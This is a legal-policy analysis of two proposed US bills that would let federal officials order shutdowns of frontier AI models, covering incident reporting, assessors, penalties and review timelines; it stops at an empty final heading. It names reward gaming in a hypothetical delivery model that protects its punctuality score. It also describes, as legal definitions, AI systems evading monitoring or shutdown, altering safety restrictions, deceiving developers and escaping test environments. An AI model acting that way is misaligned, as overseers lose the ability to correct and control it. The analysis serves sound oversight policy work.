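The bill's thresholds for deaths and damage are well below those in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. Unlike that definition, the bill does not count injuries, so an accident that badly hurt 200 people but killed nobody and did little economic damage would not qualify under this clause.

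The sabotage clause is not limited to acts by the AI system, so it also seems to cover an employee or outside hacker who blocks a shutdown. The concealment clause applies only when the system itself does the concealing.

In a loss-of-control scenario, a covered system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four examples of what the system might do: go against its developer's or operator's instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, change operating rules or safety restrictions without authorization, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorized access to its own weights.

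The definition of a loss-of-control scenario does not require harm. Suppose an online shop uses a covered model to plan its deliveries, and the shop's software scores the model for punctuality. Without being asked, the model starts leaving an hour empty in every driver's afternoon to protect its score. Every parcel still arrives on the right day, and the shop loses no money. Read literally, the definition covers this case because the model pursued a goal that neither its developer nor the shop intended. Under the clause on deaths and damage, the same unintended conduct would count only if it had killed 10 people or cost $100 million.

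Descriptions of the bill have tended to add a threshold that is not in its text. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, writes of a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, and Lieu's office describes a power over systems that can cause "catastrophic harm", but neither phrase appears in the bill.

A court might still read the definition more narrowly than its literal wording. Three of the four examples describe plainly serious events, and judges often interpret a broad phrase in light of the examples that follow it. The mention of "high-stakes" settings would also be pointless if disobedience counted everywhere. But the word "including" before the examples normally means that a list is incomplete, and the example about changing operating rules does not require high stakes. The clause on deaths and damage also sets a minimum, so a court could infer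 that Congress would have included one elsewhere if it had wanted one.

Leaving out a minimum level of harm makes sense. A system that rewrites its own safety restrictions is a warning even if it does no harm at the time, and a government that has to wait for deaths can't use a shutdown to prevent them. But the definition also covers trivial cases, and the secretary has no power to change it.

It would also be hard to apply. The bill doesn't define "goal" or provide a way to establish that a system has one. Investigators would have to infer a goal from what the system did and from any written reasoning it left, which may be wrong or incomplete. The bill also doesn't settle whose intention counts when the developer and the operator want different things. If a customer uses a model to send spam against the developer's rules, the model is pursuing the customer's goal, but "developer or operator"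 could mean that one party's intention is enough or that both must share it.

### The 15-day report

A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, whether or not it had used one of its shutdown capabilities. Faegre Drinker (2026) instead describes the report as something a company must file after using one of those capabilities. Under the Act's text, a company that suspended an account for breaking its terms of service would have nothing to report unless there was also a covered incident.

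The bill's 15-day reporting deadline matches California's ordinary one, but the bill lacks the shorter deadline for emergencies that all three state laws have. CISA's pending cyberattack rule would give companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The power to shut systems down in an emergency is of limited use if the first official notice can arrive two weeks late. The department could subpoena information sooner, but it would first have to know there was something to ask about.

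The department would also have to account for the bill's broad definition of an incident when writing the rule. Hundreds of millions of people use the largest AI services, and small departures from what a developer intended are common. The department could allow a one-line report for minor cases, but companies would still have to file one because the bill requires a report on any covered incident.

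### How a shutdown order would proceed

Before issuing an order, the secretary, acting through CISA's director, must determine that a covered incident has occurred. The secretary must also consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, but neither can veto an order. The bill does not mention CAISI, which has more experience testing AI models than CISA has, but the Commerce Department could relay CAISI's advice. The secretary does not have to hold a hearing or get a judge's approval first, and the bill sets no standard of proof.

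The secretary could act only after an incident had happened, even with strong evidence that a system was about to cause a disaster. The power is therefore narrower than Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) suggests when it describes a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous". However, the bill defines loss of control so broadly that the secretary might quickly identify an incident. For example, if the system had changed one of its safety restrictions without authorization, the secretary could act before it hurt anyone.

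The secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This requirement is the main protection against overreaction. In the case of the delivery model that protected its punctuality score, an order for more than a correction or a suspension for that one shop would be hard to defend. An order may include any of the four abilities, and the wording also allows milder steps such as throttling. It can target individual customers, because one of the four abilities is suspending an account that the secretary has identified as a risk. A breach of the company's terms of service can be enough to count as a risk, but the suspension must still be proportionate to the incident behind the order.

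As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the logs and measurements of what the system did. Investigators could then examine the model that caused the trouble. The company must also notify operators and users, as far as it can, of the order and how it might affect them. For a popular service, this would amount to a public announcement, so the government could hardly keep an order secret. Finally, the company must confirm to the secretary that it has carried out the order.

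CISA must verify this with an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The secretary must also send Congress a report that names the company and explains the determination and each action ordered. The bill sets no deadline for the report, no end date for an order and no test for lifting one, but the company can ask the department to reconsider and can go to a federal appeals court.

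### Investigations, minor violations and confidentiality

To enforce these requirements, the department could put witnesses under oath, subpoena testimony and documents, and investigate in the United States and, where the law allows, abroad. After giving a company notice and a chance for a hearing, it could fine the company up to $2 million for each day of a violation, such as failing to maintain the four abilities or to report an incident. A violation lasting a year could bring $730 million in fines, while the state laws allow at most $3 million per violation. The maximum would be higher for defying an order. In setting a fine, the secretary would have to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, the company's culpability and past violations, whether it tried in good faith to comply, and whether it came forward voluntarily. The secretary could also refer a past, current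 or expected violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for an injunction.

Minor violations do not count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery. The same exception covers "a technical defect that results in a violation", which may be broader than the sponsors intended. Lawyers often use "technical" for an error of form, such as a missing signature on a report, but in the ordinary sense, a shutdown mechanism that doesn't work also has a technical defect. Under the ordinary meaning, a company could discover that its kill switch was broken, take 30 days to repair it and never have violated the law. Because the provision applies to the whole section, a company might even invoke it after failing to carry out a shutdown order. The bill doesn't specify whose discovery starts the 30-day period.

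The public would learn little from the reports. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law under which anyone can request government records. Companies are more likely to be candid in a report that competitors and plaintiffs can't obtain, but outside researchers wouldn't see it either. The exemption doesn't forbid the department to publish its own findings. It also overrides state, local and tribal open-records laws, and is the only provision in the bill that expressly displaces state law.

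## The FRONTIER Act's disclosure, audit and reporting duties

Most of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply before something goes wrong, while the AI Kill Switch Act would mostly apply afterward. The 74-page bill would require developers to write down how they handle catastrophic risks, open that work to outside checks and report serious incidents. A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would write the rules and receive most of the reports.

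### Three tiers of developer

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. This lowest tier has no revenue test. A developer moves up a tier when its revenue and its spending on AI development over the past 36 months, including those of its affiliates, both reach the amounts below. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that each higher tier carries all the duties of the lower ones.

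| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Frontier AI framework; yearly audit; registration; quarterly summary of internal risks |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) |

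Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the spending test excludes startups. The test counts spending on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how a company accounts for it. It does not list spending on serving customers, so a company that trains models and answers requests on the same chips would have to split the chips' cost between the two uses.

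A developer has to meet both the spending and revenue tests. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion without having any revenue. It would stay in the lowest tier, because even the middle tier requires $50 million in revenue. The Canary Institute, which was preparing comments for the bill's sponsors, is more optimistic and expects in *Congress moves at tech pace* that the bill will reveal more about SSI, a secretive lab worth $32 billion. But a lab that releases nothing doesn't have to write a release report, and without revenue it doesn't need a framework, so it would only have to report incidents.

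The definition of an affiliate also has a gap: it covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but omits direct control, which such definitions normally include. The revenue of a parent company that directly owns its AI subsidiary therefore might not count.

The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise but not lower them. The Under Secretary must also consider advances in algorithms and hardware, although better algorithms would be a reason to lower the computing threshold. King would let the Under Secretary raise or lower the computing threshold, and would also cover any model that scored high enough on tests of dangerous capabilities.

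### Release reports and incident reports

Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it makes the model available to others. It must do the same after a significant change in how it offers a model, such as publishing the weights, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also describe each catastrophic risk assessment the developer made under its frontier AI framework, with the results. Developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework, so they could leave that part empty.

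A developer that first offers a model confidentially for security reasons can delay publishing its report if it sends the report to the Under Secretary in the meantime. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April might have qualified. Developers can also redact trade secrets, safety mechanisms and sensitive security details, but the Under Secretary gets an unredacted copy.

The second duty that applies to every frontier developer is to report critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

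- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, including altering or stealing them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, on the same terms as in the state laws.

Only the clause on catastrophic risk requires harm, so the list is broader than New York's or Illinois's.

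Like the state laws, the bill sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons that a model might help someone develop, so it would cover an attack in which a criminal directs every step but uses malware that a model helped write. The state definitions leave out such attacks. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

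A developer has 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so a developer could argue that it may report these incidents to law enforcement instead of the department. The sponsors probably meant to require developers to report them to both.

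The bill does not define "loss of control". Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and the developer stops it five minutes later. The Canary Institute reads the term as covering any such escape, and wants the sponsors to write that reading into the bill. But the developer could argue that it never lost control, because it could have switched the agent off at any moment. The text gives the broader reading some support, since the drafters required a materially greater catastrophic risk for deception but not for loss of control. The Under Secretary has no express power to define the term. The rules on frameworks could define it indirectly, because a framework must explain how a developer identifies incidents, but the lowest tier has no frameworks.

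An incident report need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, though the Under Secretary may require more by rule. Unlike the Department of Homeland Security under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Under Secretary could not subpoena documents or witnesses. The Canary Institute contrasts this with aviation, which has both a confidential reporting system and crash investigators with subpoena power. The criticism is fair for the two lower tiers, but after an incident at a very large developer, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment by an IVO, which would have access to the company's records, systems and staff.

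### Frameworks, audits and registration

Large developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. It has to explain how the company:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests its models against them;
- decides whether to release a model or use it internally;
- uses outsiders to check the risks and the safeguards;
- protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents.

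Each company picks its own thresholds, so one might impose extra safeguards once a model can break into a hospital's network unaided, and another only once the model succeeds nine times out of ten. The Under Secretary must issue rules setting minimum requirements for frameworks, which could narrow such differences.

A developer that broke its own published plan would violate federal law. This gives it a reason to keep the plan vague and promise little, since each firm commitment adds a way to incur a fine. The developer must review the plan every year and publish a justification for any significant change within 30 days.

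Each year, the developer must also hire an outside auditor to check whether it has substantially followed the framework. The rules on the auditor's independence, fees and access resemble those in the Illinois law, though the developer can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

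After the first year, large developers must also register with the Under Secretary, under a rule much like New York's. Their registration statements list the company's names, offices and contacts. A privately held company must also identify everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must identify only owners of 50 percent or more. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the registered developers.

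Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the Under Secretary, a large developer must submit a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. Internal use matters because a company often runs its most capable models in-house before customers can use them, as OpenAI did with its research prototype. The summaries would be confidential.

### Licensed assessors

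An auditor checks whether a developer followed its own plan, while an IVO judges whether the plan and the company's other safety measures are good enough. For example, if the plan requires two weeks of hacking tests before every release, the auditor checks that the company ran them for two weeks. The IVO judges whether two weeks is enough and whether the tests can reveal what the model can do. A very large developer needs both reviews, and the bill does not forbid it from hiring the same firm for both.

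King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Under that proposal, the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, argues that a law prescribing particular tests would soon be out of date, while competing assessors could keep improving their methods.

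To get a license, a firm must give the Under Secretary a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, how it will prescribe corrections and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary must find that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels would advise on these decisions.

The Under Secretary must revoke the license if the firm loses its independence, departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work, or relies on methods that technology has made obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if a model the firm approved turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the firm had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

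The developer chooses its IVO and presumably pays it. King expects competition to reward quality because no developer wants an assessor known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. That competition favors speed and low prices, but it doesn't reward an assessor for giving a client bad news, so the bill has to rely on the threat of losing the license for that. The bill bans fees that depend on the result for auditors, but leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs and their independence.

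An IVO must report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks require it. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to press for changes before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion of that response. By day 30, the developer must send the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the IVO's report. If the IVO later finds that an earlier approval no longer holds, it has seven days to issue a supplemental report.

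The developer must describe the actions it "has taken or intends to take", but the bill does not expressly require it to make the corrections. It might comply by saying that it intends to take no action. A bad assessment also does not block a release. Its main effects would be publicity and a record that could hurt the company in a later lawsuit. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

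If an IVO finds that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue an emergency order under a separate section of the bill. No one has a similar duty to refer risks at smaller developers, although the secretary's power covers them too.

The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits. If an IVO held a license when it assessed a model, nobody could sue it over losses from a catastrophe involving that model, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The definition of willful misconduct comes from a 2005 law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, without legal or factual justification, in disregard of an obvious and very great risk. The plaintiff would need clear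 and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would not be liable. A utility that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue an IVO for careless work, or even for deliberate misconduct, because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury.

Without immunity, a single claim could bankrupt an assessor, and few firms might enter the market. But immunity also weakens Fathom's claim that assessors would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill forbids IVOs from making knowing misrepresentations but sets no fine for them, so the main sanction would again be the loss of the license.

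### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The bill keeps the June draft's test for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which requires the developer's measures to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In principle, the IVO would multiply the value of each possible benefit and the harm of each possible catastrophe by its probability, then compare the totals.

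A model might have expected benefits of $40 billion a year and one possible catastrophe, an attack on the power grid that would do $2 trillion in harm. If the chance of the attack is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model passes. At 3 percent, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent one for an event that has never happened.

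The benefits are hard to estimate too. An IVO that counted only the developer's profits might arrive at $10 billion, while one that included customers' savings and medical discoveries might arrive at $200 billion. The model would fail at any chance of disaster above 0.5 percent a year under the low figure, but would pass even at 9 percent under the high one. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count or over what period. It excludes risks from information that people can readily find elsewhere, but not benefits that older models already provide.

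The IVO would also have to assign a dollar value to lives. At $13 million each, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, 51 deaths come to $663 million. A model with a 50 percent chance of killing 51 people would then have an expected loss of about $330 million, less than the benefits that could be claimed for many successful products.

Because the test compares totals, it can also excuse a developer from taking cheap precautions. Suppose the model with $40 billion in benefits has a 1 percent chance of causing the grid attack, and a $10 million filter would cut that chance to 0.1 percent. The filter would reduce the expected loss from $20 billion to $2 billion, but the model passes without it. A test based on whether each precaution was worth its cost would require the filter.

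The Under Secretary could settle some of these questions in the rules on assessments. Otherwise, IVOs would probably rely on professional judgment and could disagree about the same model. The uncertainty also affects IVOs, because the Under Secretary would have to apply the same test to decide whether a model they had approved failed it.

### Timetable and penalties

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
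| On enactment | Duties to publish release reports and to tell law enforcement about imminent dangers begin |
| Within 180 days | Under Secretary issues rules on frameworks, IVO licenses and modifications, and opens the channel for incident reports |
| Within one year | Large developers publish frameworks, hire auditors and register |
| By January 1, 2028 | Under Secretary sends Congress and the president the first yearly summary of incidents |
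| Within one year of the first IVO license | Very large developers hire an IVO |

The 72-hour duty also has no start date of its own, but developers must use the department's reporting channel, so they can't comply until that channel exists. A company that reaches one of the upper tiers later would generally have 90 days to comply.

The IVO system would start last, and the bill sets no deadline for licensing the first IVO. If the Under Secretary finished the rules on time and took another six months to license a firm, very large developers would have until two years after enactment to hire one. The first assessment might arrive six months later. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned against the draft, wrote in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that it expects the IVO market to take years to develop, while the bill's limits on state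 laws would apply at once.

As in the draft, a developer that broke the disclosure, audit or assessment rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so publishing a framework 90 days late could cost $90 million. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, would have to sue to collect these penalties.

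The penalty provision for the IVO rules seems to contain a mistake. It lists the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in, which a developer can't violate, and omits the next subsection, on recordkeeping. Other references cite definitions by letter, although the definitions are numbered. Congress could easily correct these errors.

### Changes from the June draft

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
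|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed for the lowest tier | More than $50 million in the previous year | None |
| Test for needing a framework | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Test for needing an IVO | Same as for a framework | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
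| Who checks that developers follow their frameworks | IVO | Auditor |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| IVO refers imminent catastrophic risks to | Attorney General, within seven days | Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours |
| Official in charge | Director of CAISI | Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Expiry of developers' duties | After three years | None |

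The sponsors dropped the draft's titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. They also moved some companies to lighter supervision. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue would have needed an IVO under the draft but would need only an auditor under the bill.

The draft also counted any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures" as an incident, which could have required a report on every successful jailbreak. Under the bill, a jailbreak like the one Amazon found in Fable 5 would not be an incident by itself. The sponsors dropped a requirement that frameworks cover the risk of an internally used model getting around its oversight, but added the quarterly summaries of internal risk. Developers would therefore have to report such risks to the government but might not have to publish a plan for them.

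The bill omits the draft's whistleblower section. Anyone could still report an incident to the Under Secretary confidentially, but an employer who found out that an employee had made a report could fire them without violating the bill. The Canary Institute calls the section the draft's "best-thought-out provision" and wants it restored. California law protects workers there, but a national reporting system would also depend on people in states without such protection.

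Under the draft, the disclosure and IVO duties and the bar on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have had a year to prepare, so the duties would have applied for about two years. The bill makes the duties and the limits on states permanent. This gives firms more reason to invest in becoming IVOs, but it also removes the deadline for Congress to revisit the system.

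*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026) points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the post of Under Secretary, whose office would administer these duties. The Secretary of Commerce would fill the post without Senate confirmation, which every other under secretary in the department needs. The draft would have funded CAISI to do the work and let it pay technical experts above the usual government scale. The bill doesn't mention CAISI, authorizes no money and lets the Under Secretary charge fees only for registration. The new office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules.

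## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders compared with shutdown orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model from the day the bill became law, without waiting for the new office's rules. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, so someone would have to hold that post, but the Secretary could fill it the same day.

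Under either bill, a cabinet secretary could stop a model without first going to court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is easy to overlook because the bill's full name includes the word "transparency", while the other bill's title includes "kill switch". King, who supports the FRONTIER Act, mentions the power only briefly and calls it "a unique provision", although Lieu and Moran introduced a bill with a similar power on the same day.

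### What the Secretary of Commerce must find

Under section 8, the Secretary must find that a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The danger must meet the bill's usual threshold for a catastrophic risk, but it need not have hurt anyone yet.

It is less clear how soon the harm must be expected. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only the possibility of a catastrophe. Suppose experts see a 1 percent chance that, within five years, someone will use a model to build a cyber weapon and do $2 billion in damage. The risk is present today even though the attack may be years away, so on a literal reading the Secretary could suspend the model. The developer would object that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. It could also point out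 that the Secretary may skip advance notice when "the imminence of the catastrophic risk" leaves no time for it, which makes sense only if imminence refers to the timing of the harm. The developer's reading is better, but Congress should make it explicit in the definition.

The Secretary does not have to consider a model's benefits, so the Secretary could suspend a model even if an independent verification organization (IVO) had concluded that its benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

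The finding must be in writing and give the facts and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must also apply them to the model in a technical assessment. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and without them no assessment is required. The Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints, can't block an order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes a stronger check, under which Commerce's export-control bureau could restrict a model only after CAISI, the department's testing body, had made a written finding.

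### What an order can cover

An emergency order can apply to all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use. It can single out certain people, purposes or ways of accessing the model, and it can depend on whether the developer has particular safeguards. For example, the Secretary could bar a company from offering a model's coding features to the public until it installed a better filter, while letting hospitals and power utilities keep full access.

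The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can cover development, so the Secretary could halt a training run. The AI Kill Switch Act's list of possible actions covers only running a system and giving people access to it. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary of Homeland Security might argue that a proportionate response to an incident could include pausing work on the model's successor. A court would probably hesitate to read such a large power into a bill that never mentions training.

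An emergency order also covers every version of the model made by changing its weights, unless the order says otherwise. This includes versions trained further, merged with another model or compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Without this rule, a developer could briefly retrain a suspended model, rename it and put it back online.

The order also covers any model developed after the order arrives and trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the numbers it computes while running). Developers often use one model's answers to train the next, so an order against this year's model could delay next year's, even if the new one were safer. The order wouldn't cover a separate model trained on the suspended model's answers but finished before the order arrived, unless the Secretary named it. The bill doesn't explain what happens to a model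 that is partly trained when the order arrives.

The order binds the developer, its affiliates and whoever takes over their business. It also binds anyone who knows about the order and works with them on the suspended activity, such as a cloud company that hosts the model. It would not normally bind a stranger who had downloaded a published copy of the weights.

### Lifting and publishing an order

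Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, a timeline for compliance and any fix that could remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order, in whole or in part, once the developer meets those conditions or the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can apply to have the order rescinded at any time, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. After one refusal, the Secretary can summarily deny further applications that rest on the same facts.

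Section 8 does not require an order to be proportionate to the incident, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, so the Secretary could begin by suspending a model completely. The duty to rescind partly makes up for this. If blocking requests about hacking would remove the danger, the developer could apply to have the rest of the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to agree.

The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The Secretary does not have to publish provisional orders, which are temporary and come before final orders, or refusals to rescind. Customers would notice if a popular service went offline, but the public might not learn for weeks that the government had stopped a company from using a model internally. Four congressional committees would get a copy of every order within three days.

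| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA's director | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Before or after harm | Only after an incident, which need not have caused harm | Before or after |
| Scope | Running a system and access to it; training not mentioned | Development, deployment and internal use, including modified and derived models |
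| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Review by the department | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days | Hearing request within 10 days, decision within 30 days |
| Review by a court | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days of the order | D.C. federal district court, after a final order |
| Maximum civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |
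| Criminal penalty | None | Up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both |

The two triggers cover different situations. If tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, Commerce could act before anyone tried to make one, while Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident. But if a model hid one harmless action from its developer's monitoring software, Homeland Security could act at once, and Commerce would need evidence that the behavior pointed to a catastrophe.

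Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to build a shutdown function in advance, and it doesn't require Commerce to check that a company has obeyed an order.

### The two timelines

Suppose a company receives an order at 5:21 pm on a Friday, the hour at which Commerce's export letter reached Anthropic in June.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. Weekends count, so the deadline is 5:21 pm on Sunday, day 2. The department then has five days to decide, until day 7 at the latest. If it doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force throughout.

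The company has 60 days from the order to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so a company refused reconsideration on day 7 has 53 days left. The bill doesn't require the company to ask for reconsideration first, so it could go to court on the first evening and ask the judges to suspend the order while they consider the case. A company that hasn't petitioned by day 60 is in a weak position because the order has no end date. It could ask the department to lift the order and perhaps sue over a refusal, but the bill provides no procedure for this.

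Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary normally starts with a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if there is no time. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination of the risk to issue a provisional order. The developer has 10 days after receiving the order to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A developer that requests a hearing on the last day might not get a decision until 40 days after receiving the order.

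The provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. If the developer asked for a hearing on day 1 and the Secretary ruled on day 31, the order would lapse on day 38. If the Secretary ruled on day 40, it would lapse on day 45 rather than day 47. Before the provisional order lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires the full written finding and lasts 90 days. A final order issued on day 45 would end on day 135, and successive renewals could extend it to day 225, day 315 and day 405. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, but the bill doesn't limit how many times the order can be renewed.

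A missed deadline has opposite effects under the two bills. If Homeland Security ignores a petition, the model stays off, while if Commerce never rules on a request for a hearing, it can't issue a final order and the provisional order lapses on day 45. Commerce can't then issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Trahan's office presents this burden of proof as a protection for developers, but the bill doesn't define adequate evidence, and either the Secretary or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary would judge the order. The right to see the evidence may protect developers more, because the Secretary must give them all the information behind the order, and the bill makes no exception for classified material. Anthropic complained in June that the government had given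 it no details.

The main weakness of section 8's review process is that no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. A Secretary could take a model offline for 18 days, as long as the June export controls lasted, or even for 45, then let the order lapse without a judge ruling on whether the evidence supported it. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional, but this may not cover a company that accepts the law and thinks the Secretary used it in retaliation. Such retaliation is plausible. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalls that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the government used its models, and that some would call the June controls retaliation.

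After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The court can set the order aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, a standard that usually favors the government. The order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise.

Writing on the day the bills were introduced, Rasser wanted Congress to create a narrow emergency power with written determinations, strict time limits, proportionality and judicial review. Section 8 comes closer to this than the AI Kill Switch Act does, except on proportionality and early access to a court. Rasser also wanted a 72-hour review before any temporary order, followed by independent validation and a written determination within 30 days. Section 8 allows 45 days and requires no outside validation.

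### Ten days of defiance

A company that ignored a shutdown order for ten days could owe up to $200 million under the AI Kill Switch Act, at $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty for a single violation of an emergency order would be $100 million, at $10 million a day.

Total penalties under the FRONTIER Act could be higher because the penalty applies to each violation. If an order suspended both public access and internal use, and the developer continued both, the government could count two violations a day and ask for $200 million. A cloud company that knew about the order and kept hosting the model could owe another $100 million. Homeland Security could impose its penalties itself, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Attorney General would have to sue, and the company could not use that case to argue that a final order was invalid.

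Fines alone might not deter the largest companies. The AI Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, and the FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day comes to $3.65 billion. A company whose model brought in more than a bill's annual total would take in more by defying an order than it could owe in fines under that bill. Under both bills, the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that disobeyed the court would risk being held in contempt. The FRONTIER Act would require the court to issue that order once the government shows that someone has violated an emergency order or is about to.

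Only the FRONTIER Act includes prison as a penalty. Anyone who willfully violates an emergency order, or willfully directs, induces or procures a violation, could face it, including an executive who told engineers to leave the model running. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the prison penalty a first for a bill on frontier AI.

### The exclusivity clause

Obernolte and Lieu both signed the June 18 letter asking Commerce to explain its legal authority for the export controls, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Lieu then proposed a new power for Homeland Security, while Obernolte proposed one for Commerce and added a clause to stop the rest of the government from using any other.

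The clause makes section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may limit a developer's work on, deployment of, or use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause applies if that risk is all or a substantial part of the reason for the action. Another law can authorize such an action only if it "expressly refers to this section". An action that violates the clause is unenforceable, and the developer can sue to stop it.

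The Canary Institute guesses in *Congress moves at tech pace* that Congress is trying to take back some control from the executive branch, and perhaps to keep the Pentagon away from the models. It also warns that if a model were attacking computer networks, CISA would handle the defense and the FBI would investigate, but only Commerce, which has little experience of such emergencies, could restrict the model. The bill doesn't explain how the three should coordinate. But the clause protects only a developer's own activities, so it would not stop the FBI from shutting down servers where thieves were running stolen weights.

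### If both bills became law

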